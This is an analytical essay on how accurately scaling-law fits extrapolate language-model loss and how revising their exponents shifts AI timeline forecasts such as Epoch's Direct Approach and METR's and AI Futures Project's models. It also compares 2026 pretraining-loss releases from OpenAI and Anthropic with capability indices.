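A flat curve makes it easier to predict the loss a planned run will reach than the compute needed to reach a given loss. On this curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 3.5 percent, so even a crude method would predict the loss fairly well. But a small percentage error in the predicted loss becomes a percentage error about 50 times as large in the compute estimate.

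By this standard, the Delphi forecast was accurate in both senses, because a 0.2 percent error in loss corresponds to about 11 percent of compute. A 1 percent error, which Marin accepted for its next two models, can correspond to a 1.7-fold difference in compute. That matters when a team uses loss to measure how much compute a new recipe saves. Marin estimates that its 129-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times less compute in theory than the Delphi recipe would have. On the refitted curve, a saving of that size changes the loss by only about 3 percent at a fixed budget, so a 1 percent error would obscure a substantial part of it.

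The flatness of the curve can't be the whole explanation, because on the same curve a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of about 6 percent in loss, and a 146-fold difference to about 15 percent, far more than the errors in the record. The results also differ because Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws that the runs allowed, while Marin made one forecast with the law its procedure returned, which could easily have been somewhere in the middle. A successful forecast shows that the procedure worked for that recipe and that distance, and repeated successes make luck less likely, but the test runs alone still didn't rule out the extremes.

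Mlodozeniec and Frei mention that, in their experience, fits extrapolate better when errors are scored on the logarithm of the loss rather than on the loss itself, but they present no experiment to support this. If they are right, the faster fitting method that Czech and colleagues recommend has a drawback, because its shortcut doesn't work with the logarithmic score.

The flatness makes mistakes in choosing a model's size less harmful. The two candidate sizes for Llama 3 look very different, but on the refitted Chinchilla curve, choosing the wrong one wastes an estimated 6.5 percent of the compute, which raises the loss by only about 0.001 nats. Nobody would notice that difference in the finished model, so a successful run is very weak evidence that the scaling law used to choose its size was correct.

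How flat the curve is depends on the text. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a post by an AI company, gives losses on held-out mathematics problems for models trained with one recipe at increasing budgets. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, the loss fell 16 percent, from 0.770 to 0.647 bits per byte, compared with about 5 percent over the same range on the refitted Chinchilla curve for general web text. On the steeper curve, a 1 percent error in loss changes the compute estimate by only about 14 percent. Forecasters can therefore estimate compute more accurately using text on which the loss is still falling quickly.

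### Where the curve can bend or break

Every forecast in the record assumes that the relation found in small runs will also hold in larger ones. That assumption can fail if the formula has the wrong shape or if something in the training changes.

The Chinchilla formula is certainly wrong for very small amounts of training data. Its predicted loss grows without limit as the number of training tokens approaches zero, but a model that has learned nothing can give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that model's loss is ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. Below about 3 million training tokens, the refitted formula predicts a higher loss than this, even for an infinitely large model. The error doesn't affect planning, because the runs that developers fit use far more data. But it shows that the formula is an approximation for a middle range, and no experiment has established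 the upper end of that range.

Extrapolating the loss usually depends on extrapolating the training settings too. The ideal learning rate falls as runs get longer, so Delphi's recipe multiplies it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, the factor is about 0.19. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model uses a newer fitted rule, in which the learning rate falls with the 0.35th power of both the number of tokens and the width of the network. If such a rule is slightly off, the error grows with distance from the test runs and bends the loss curve upward, much as the fixed warmup distorted the small runs of 2020. The forecast is then wrong even though the scaling law is correct for well-tuned models.

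Delphi's warmup takes 10 percent of every run and its decay takes 20 percent, which removes the error that Porian and colleagues found in the 2020 recipe. Delphi's forecast may have succeeded as much because of this kind of care as because of the fitting.

Changing the data or the architecture changes the scaling curve itself. Dial notes that the loss of the 67-billion-parameter model can't be compared directly with that of the 129-billion-parameter one, because its training mix contained more code, which is easier to predict. During the 535-billion-parameter run, the team changed the data mixture and twice lengthened the stretches of text that the model processes at once. Each change shifts the training loss independently of scale. Open Athena therefore forecasts a score on Paloma, a benchmark that stays the same when the training mix changes.

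Some failures only appear in large or long runs. In the weeks before the launch, Dial's team looked for problems that the small experiments might have hidden. On its new hardware, a numerical fault made the size of the output layer's parameters collapse about once in 10,000 updates, in roughly one run out of ten. A short test run would probably miss a fault that rare, but the 535-billion-parameter run needed about 390,000 updates of 46.1 million tokens each. In another test, training looked stable until the team raised the embedding layer's learning rate by 20 percent, which increased the largest spikes in its gradient from 6 times the typical size to about 60 times. A model trained without a particular penalty on its output scores did well at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, but its loss blew up in over-trained runs.

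These faults hadn't happened in the smaller runs, so no fit to those runs could have included them. Forecasts come true partly because engineers find and fix such problems first. A scaling law therefore describes the results a well-run training programme will get, and a forecast for a less experienced team should have a wider margin of error.

One practical check is to test the fit on larger runs, as Marin did for Delphi. Besides the 81 runs used for the fit, the team trained seven larger ones at about 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, and repeated some with different random starting points. A bend in the curve would have appeared at 10^21 or 10^22, before the largest run. The repeats show how much the loss varies by chance, which most studies can't measure because they train each model once. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge this limit in their own analysis, since repeating the same runs would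 give slightly different losses and therefore a different family of near-best laws.

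## Which capability forecasts depend on these exponents, and how far would they move?

Revising a scaling exponent can change a capability forecast only if the forecast uses a fitted loss curve. Few forecasts use one directly. More use one indirectly, when estimating how quickly algorithms improve, and many don't use one at all.

### Where the fits enter

*AI Futures Model* (December 2025), an update from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reviews the main methods for forecasting AI progress. Some of them don't use scaling laws, so revising the published exponents would not change the dates they give. One is a 2023 survey of AI academics, which gave a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Another method extends the revenue of leading AI companies, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, until it reaches $100 trillion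 around the end of 2031. A third extends a benchmark score over time. The best-known example uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs.

The AI Futures Model also starts from the time horizon, but relates it to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The group guesses what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, then extends the trend to find how much effective compute that takes. The model does not use a loss exponent as an input. With median settings, its forecast for an AI that can replace a company's programmers is 2032.

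The same is true of METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute. Going from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The note starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, and its median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. The note describes its parameter values as educated guesses.

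*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also links task length to compute without using loss as an intermediate step. It observes that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, and builds a theory in which growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. An algorithmic multiplier converts training compute into effective compute.

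Epoch AI's interactive forecast of transformative AI, by contrast, builds on the Direct Approach and takes its target directly from the Chinchilla law. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Forecast | What sets the target | Where a loss fit enters | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Loss low enough for text to pass as human | In the target | 2029, transformative AI |
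| AI Futures Project | Time horizon against effective compute | Estimates of software progress | 2032, superhuman coder |
| METR | Automated share of research against effective compute | Estimates of software progress | 2032, 99% of AI research |
| GATE, a later Epoch model | Compute estimate based on the human brain | Estimates of software progress | 2034, AGI |
| Revenue trend | Revenue of AI companies | Nowhere | 2031, $100 trillion a year |
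| 2023 survey | Respondents' judgement | Nowhere | 2047 or 2116, AGI |

### How the Direct Approach turns loss into a date

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Epoch researchers Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be told apart from a competent person's. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Hardly any game lasts that long, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also excel at a game without playing like a person, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute required.

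For language, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Use the scaling law to find the reducible loss, L − E, for a given amount of compute. If the floor E equals the entropy of human text, the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities, starts with even odds that a text is human or machine-written, and updates after every token. Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds by L − E on average. To be 90 percent sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or a shift of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Because one verdict in ten is wrong, the average shift at the end is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76.
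3. Multiply by a slowdown factor s, because human judges need more text than an ideal one.
4. Choose the length of text over which a model must pass as human to be transformative.
5. Work back to the compute that gives this length, and find the year in which developers will have that much.

The first three steps give

length = 1.76·s/(L − E)

Since L − E falls as C^(−γ), the length grows as C^γ. This relationship is linear only on logarithmic axes, with a slope of about 0.155, though Barnett and Besiroglu describe it simply as linear. Increasing the length tenfold takes 10^(1/γ) times the compute, which is 10^6.5 with the original Chinchilla constants and 10^5.6 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

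Epoch AI used a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens long, as its reference point for the required length and polled its staff. The poll gave an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value near 21,000. Another poll gave a median slowdown factor of 53. The table applies the formula to these middle values.

| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss with Chinchilla's compute, well allocated | 0.225 nats | 0.156 nats |
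| Length before an ideal judge is 90% sure | 8 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Length with a slowdown of 53 | 420 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Extra compute for ten times the length | 10^6.5 | 10^5.6 |
| Compute to reach 21,000 tokens | 6 × 10^34 FLOPs | 3 × 10^32 FLOPs |

Correcting the constants cuts the requirement about 220-fold. Roughly a factor of 10 comes from the higher refitted floor, which makes the starting gap smaller, and a factor of 21 comes from the larger exponent.

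Epoch AI projected spending on training, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms to get a date. Spending and price give the physical compute available each year, and algorithmic progress turns that into effective compute. In the model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes the requirement. The model limits spending to a small share of world output and puts a ceiling on algorithmic gains, so growth in effective compute slows in later decades.

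### How far the date moves

In May 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis published a test of how much the exponents matter. The group ran the Python notebook that accompanied the Epoch report with three sets of Chinchilla constants and changed nothing else.

| Constants | Median compute required | Median date | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10^36 FLOPs | 2054 | 43% |
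| Refit, five outliers left out | 10^34 FLOPs | 2044 | 62% |
| Refit, outliers included | 10^33 FLOPs | 2040 | 69% |

The notebook samples from whole distributions, so its requirements are higher than those calculated from the middle values, but they fall by a similar amount, about two orders of magnitude. A solver that stopped too early had pushed the median back by ten years, and five badly fitting runs out of 245 account for another four years.

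That is a large effect, but guesses about other inputs move the date further. Convergence Analysis also varied the slowdown factor and the required length in Epoch's interactive version, which had a median of 2033 at the time. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced Epoch's growth rates with those from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) and 89 experts. The default median at that time was 2036.

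| Change to the interactive model | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100, instead of 7 to 433 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2033 | 2057 |
| Experts' growth rates | 2036 | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' growth rates | 2036 | 2065 |

Spending growth mattered most in Hadshar's comparison, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to rise 6 to 11 percent a year, compared with Epoch's 34 to 91 percent. The tournament closed in October 2022, and the superforecasters' range now looks much too low.

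Hadshar's comparison also shows that the forecasters would have put little trust in the result. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent when asked directly. With the experts' inputs it gave 65 percent, and the experts themselves gave 16 percent. Part of the gap may come from the survey's definition, which required a year in which world output grew more than 15 percent above its previous peak.

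The exponent also magnifies every error in the required length and the slowdown factor, which the first table doesn't show. Epoch's 80 percent range for the length spans a factor of 111, which becomes a factor of 10^11.5 in compute when γ = 0.178. Changing the staff poll's estimate by a factor of two changes the compute requirement 49-fold, so a modest disagreement about what counts as human-level writing changes the forecast more than most disputes about fitting.

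Epoch's interactive model allows for uncertainty in the exponents by drawing α and β from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.05, wide enough to include the refitted values. But it draws A and B separately and keeps them close to their published values, whereas in the refit B had to rise fivefold to offset the larger β. Lowering α by 0.05 while holding A at 406 raises the predicted loss of a billion-parameter model by 0.64 nats, which the DeepMind runs rule out. Epoch's range therefore includes many scaling laws that contradict the data and excludes those that fit well because a change in one constant offsets a change in another.

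### Objections, and Epoch's later view

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Nuño Sempere liked the approach and recommended publication, but described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The forecast holds only if scaling laws continue and several simplifications do little harm. Sempere especially disliked the slowdown factor, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. Real judges probably also misread some evidence, which a constant slowdown can't represent. The formula also fits badly if a model's text is nearly perfect but contains an occasional obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI images, because a judge could then go from unsure to certain in one token.

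Sempere also called E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting the other parameters. This matters because the method needs E to be the true entropy of human text. If the fitted E is 0.05 nats too high, the gap between the model and human text never shrinks below 0.05 nats, however much compute developers use. With a slowdown of 53, the length then can't exceed about 1,900 tokens, which is too short for a typical scientific paper. Published estimates of E for the DeepMind runs differ by more than 0.2 nats.

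The coupled fit to the Farseer runs has the opposite problem. Its loss floor is 0.03 nats, so nearly the whole loss would count as a detectable difference from human writing, and an ideal judge would spot a current model within about a token. With the fit's loss exponent of 0.07, making a model's text take ten times as long to detect would require 10^14 times the compute. That forecast isn't credible, but the coupled formula fits those runs well, and the Direct Approach provides no grounds for rejecting it.

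Convergence Analysis asked whether a law for internet text applies to scientific writing, and whether data would run out first. Under the refitted law, a compute-optimal run of 3 × 10^32 FLOPs needs about 2 × 10^16 tokens, some 6,000 times the English web text that Liu and colleagues had left after removing near-duplicates. Better algorithms, rather than physical compute, would have to meet most of the compute requirement.

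Barnett and Besiroglu listed many of these uncertainties themselves. They thought the required length was a bigger unknown than the scaling law. They also proposed, but had not run, an experiment to measure the slowdown factor, in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90 percent sure of its origin.

Epoch AI describes the model's output as an illustration of what extrapolation gives, not as its authors' overall view. It has also revised the model in ways unrelated to the exponents. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch shrank the logarithmic distance between each requirement and 10^25 FLOPs to five-sevenths of its original size. That lowers a requirement of 10^35 FLOPs to about 10^32, a bigger change than correcting the constants makes. In October 2023, Epoch also began assuming faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress, and the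 published median is now 2029.

That median still uses the original constants. Epoch last updated its page in March 2024, a month before the refit came out, when it switched off the interactive features. According to AI Futures Project, Epoch's later model, GATE, bases its compute requirement on comparisons with the human brain, as forecasters did before the Direct Approach. An error in the loss exponent therefore no longer affects the compute requirement in GATE.

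### What effective compute hides

Effective compute lets forecasters combine better algorithms and bigger compute budgets on one scale. If a new training recipe needs 10^24 FLOPs to reach a loss that last year's recipe would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOPs to reach, the new recipe is three times as efficient, and the run counts as 3 × 10^24 effective FLOPs.

Usually nobody has trained last year's recipe with the larger budget, so researchers estimate its result from its fitted loss curve. Any error in extrapolating that curve therefore affects the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Because the curve is so flat, a 1 percent error in the loss at 10^23 FLOPs could make a true threefold gain appear to be between about 1.8-fold and 5-fold. METR's note lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in its forecast.

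There is a deeper problem with treating efficiency as a single number. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ₁) with the old algorithm and C^(−γ₂) with the new one. The factor by which the new algorithm saves compute is then

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

where C is what the old algorithm would need. As with optimizers, the new algorithm's advantage is constant only if the exponents are equal. A pair of exponents as close as 0.155 and 0.178 is enough to make the advantage 2.4 times larger after a thousandfold increase in compute.

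In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects by removing or reversing individual improvements in a small transformer, such as newer activation functions and normalisation. Most changed efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total at small scale was below 100-fold. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or 2.83 times a year.

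They then trained LSTMs (which dominated language modelling before 2017) and transformers at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the assumed floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. Given their transformer's loss exponent of 0.093, the two ratios imply an exponent of about 0.07 for the LSTM. The transformer's exponent barely changed when they reverted the improvements made since 2017 or replaced Adam with plain gradient descent.

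Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical large compute budget in 2023, the estimates show that switching from LSTMs to transformers improved compute efficiency 352-fold. Replacing Kaplan's allocation with Chinchilla's improved it 3.7-fold, and changes that work equally well at every scale improved it 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla switch is scale-dependent because following the wrong allocation exponent wastes more compute at larger scales.

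The evidence that some gains grow with scale is good, but the 352 figure is a rough guess. These figures have the same weakness as other long extrapolations. They come from tiny models and assume a loss floor of 1.9 nats, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the multipliers could be sensitive to the LSTM exponent. Few people have tuned LSTMs at scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also tested no changes to the training data, and the analysis stops at 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

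The consequence for measurement is easier to establish, because it follows from the definition. Gundlach and colleagues found that when training budgets grow 4.1 times a year, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, it stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. The growth relative to LSTMs looks like steady invention, but it comes from an advantage that grows as roughly the 0.35 power of compute, and nobody discovers anything after the first year.

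A forecast goes wrong if it applies such a growth rate to a period when compute grows more slowly. As a rough illustration, suppose that software efficiency grows fivefold a year while compute grows 2.6-fold, and that part of the software growth is really compute growth raised to the power 0.35. That part accounts for 1.4-fold a year, leaving 3.6-fold for real discoveries. If compute growth fell to 1.25-fold, effective compute would grow 4.8-fold a year. A forecaster who kept software growth at fivefold would expect 6.3-fold and predict dates about 15 percent too close. The 0.35 exponent describes the largest architectural change of the past decade, so the error for recent improvements is probably smaller.

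### Does this weaken the case for an intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate without more hardware. In many models, whether this happens depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, while progress slows down if r is below 1.

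Scale-dependent algorithms inflate the numerator of that ratio. Researchers measured past efficiency gains while compute was growing quickly, but compute would stay nearly constant during a software explosion. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this and asks how large the effect is. In his invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOPs and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company trained the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOPs, the 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

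Davidson concludes that the bias is small, guessing that companies compare each new algorithm with one only a few months old. If that guess is right, the reasoning is sound. The older algorithm's curve already includes any benefit it gains from scale, so a new comparison doesn't count that benefit again. Compute that grows 2.6-fold in a year grows only 27 percent in three months, so the newest algorithm's advantage can grow only a little before someone measures it. The 22,000-fold estimate covers 11 years, so it is much more exposed to the bias.

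Even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln 2.5 is 24 percent less than ln 3.3, so in Davidson's yearly example a measured r of 1.3 would fall to about 1. A measured r of 2 would stay well above 1, but one of 1.2 could fall below it. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the efficiency of new algorithms at the previous generation's compute, which would settle the size of the bias. That comparison needs only a smaller training run of the new recipe and a reading from the old recipe's curve much closer to the data it was fitted to.

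### From compute error to years

An error in a compute requirement becomes an error in a date once it is divided by the rate at which compute grows:

years = ln(error factor) / ln(growth per year)

The table below applies this to the 14-fold and 146-fold disagreements between equally good fits, and to the 220-fold effect of correcting Chinchilla's constants. The growth rate to use depends on what the forecast counts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports in November 2026 that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, the rate METR assumes. Multiplying that by METR's fivefold software progress gives 13-fold annual growth in effective compute. The training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, and fivefold is a common round figure.

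| Growth per year | 14-fold error | 146-fold error | 220-fold (correcting Chinchilla's constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13× (compute and software) | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 5× | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 4.1× | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 2.6× (compute alone) | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 1.25× | 12 | 22 | 24 |

At current rates, the ambiguity in the fits shifts forecasts by one to two years if software progress continues, and by three to five if only hardware counts. The largest run can grow faster than total capacity for a while if developers give it a larger share of their chips. The first row also relies on a software growth rate that researchers estimate partly from the same kind of curves. If software efficiency grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, a target 1,000 times beyond today's effective compute would arrive in 3.4 years instead of 2.7.

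By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase in length in the Direct Approach takes 5.0 years of 13-fold annual growth if γ = 0.178, and 5.8 years if γ = 0.155. With growth in compute alone, it takes about 13.5 and 15.7 years, respectively.

The forecasts based on effective compute have larger problems than these. In METR's sensitivity analysis, the dates depended mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how readily extra effective compute turns into automation. According to the note, one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the forecast date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. AI Futures Project says its median forecast became three to five years later mainly because it changed how it modelled the automation of research.

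The last row of the table shows why the notebook's median moved by ten years when its requirement fell only about a hundredfold. A hundredfold over ten years is growth of about 1.6-fold a year, far slower than today's. Projected growth in spending and algorithms has largely levelled off by the 2040s and 2050s, so each order of magnitude takes much longer to cross. Correcting the exponent therefore has fairly little effect on a forecast that puts transformative AI around 2030, but the same correction can move a forecast that puts it after 2045 by a decade or more.

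## Does an accurate forecast of loss give an accurate forecast of capability?

A planned model's predicted loss doesn't tell a forecaster what the model will be able to do. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, while forecasts are about abilities such as writing software or doing research. The Direct Approach connects the two by estimating how long a text a model could write that would pass as human, and forecasts based on effective compute leave loss out of the final step. Outsiders could hardly compare loss with ability in the leading models until November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for several generations of their models.

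### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. The kind of scaling law discussed so far describes only this stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Companies measure the loss on the base model, so the figure does not reflect anything the model learns in the second stage.

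The table compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models have gained about 17 points a year on it. The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

| Model | Loss of the base model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
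| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130, 133, 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 nats in loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index, which is more than a year of progress at the usual pace. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models by a clear margin, but it scored 12 points below o3 and was also behind o1. Ranking the four models by a perfect forecast of their losses would therefore have wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

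A model's ability can change a lot while its average loss barely changes. Suppose a programming task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 37 percent of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes 90 percent. Between the two models, the loss on the tokens that decide those steps falls from about 0.010 to 0.001 nats. If such tokens are a tenth of the held-out text, the average loss falls by less than 0.001 nats, about half the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Reinforcement learning rewards this kind of improvement because the checker scores the finished task. It can also teach a model to notice and repair its own mistakes, which next-token loss does not reward.

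### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Tracking how quickly the predictors improve should therefore explain much of the progress in AI. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.)

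The release covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises from 37 to 47 percent.

The fall was far from steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which METR published two days later, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses plotted against date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Thirteen points are few for a fit with a break in it, and the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on the method, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open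 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

Extending the old line from February to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.017 nats. The new line gives 0.117.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Each company tests on its own code, so their loss values can't be compared directly, and their slopes can be compared only roughly.

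### Why no fixed exponent foresaw the break

A scaling exponent relates loss to compute, and the OpenAI figures plot loss against date. To get from one to the other, suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where C is effective compute, and that effective compute grows g-fold each year. Then

dL/dt = −γ · ln g · (L − E)

If the exponent is constant and growth is steady, the loss falls by less each year because L − E keeps shrinking. A forecaster who trusted such a law in 2025 would have expected OpenAI's loss to fall more and more slowly.

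Under the same equation, a slope seven times as steep at the same loss requires ln g to be seven times as large. Suppose the exponent is 0.178, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, and the floor for this code lies 0.3 nats below OpenAI's loss at the time of the break. The old slope then corresponds to effective compute growing 1.5-fold a year, and the new one to about 19-fold. Both growth rates depend on the assumed floor and on an exponent estimated on web text rather than code, but the factor of seven in ln g holds for any fixed exponent and floor.

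The exponent may have been right. The law gives the loss for a chosen model size, amount of data and training recipe, but it doesn't predict which of these a company will choose, or when. The series also mixes models that OpenAI built for different purposes. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release but wanted to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. That plot would distinguish a larger run of an old recipe, which would lie further along the same curve, from a better recipe, which would lie below it. Outsiders can't make that distinction when the axis shows dates.

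### What could have caused it

One explanation is that AI systems now speed up the research that improves pretraining. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published four days before the loss figures, measures how coding agents affect the company's research, using metrics such as agent usage, lines of code and experiments. If agents let researchers try more changes to a training recipe, efficiency should rise faster on the same chips. But Pachocki expects a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so AI's largest effect on this research would come after the break.

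In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a more mundane account, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then had far more chips available than its last big run had used. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves enough time for a run of three or four months, the length outside estimates give for the largest training runs. gw called this the explanation to beat and faulted METR for leaving it out.

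The losses fit gw's account well. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so part of the fall in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a larger model. The comparison with Anthropic also supports this account, because both companies use coding agents heavily, and their curves should bend by similar amounts if agents were the main cause. However, a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster at all, so AI-assisted research may well account for a smaller part of the speedup.

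Problems with the measurement could also create or exaggerate a break. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. One is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss per token about 5 percent higher. At a loss of 0.91 nats per token, that is an increase of 0.048 nats, or two years of progress at the old rate. The tokenizer change could make the loss seem to fall more slowly before 2026 than it did, but it came too early to explain the faster fall afterwards.

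The held-out sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Chance is probably not the problem, because every model is tested on the same text and much of the random error cancels when the models are compared. The choice of text is a more serious worry. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of that choice. He argues that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code falls faster than their loss on text in general.

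Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) tested part of this on models whose parameters anyone can download. The losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix rose and fell together, and the choice of text hardly affected the relation between loss and ability. That weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, since OpenAI's training mix may have shifted more than those of the models Ivanov could test. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

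Any forecast that extends the new line depends on what caused the break in slope. OpenAI has a model with a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. At the old rate, it would take around three years. The steep slope would end when the backlog ran out if a backlog caused the break, but it could persist or steepen if the cause was AI-assisted research.

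### Loss and ability sped up at different times

METR found no break in early 2026 that matches the sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls, either in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A change that large should be visible in what the models can do.

The capability indices do show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page that began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index about doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's about doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began using large-scale reinforcement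 learning, which makes the popular explanation that coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration less convincing.

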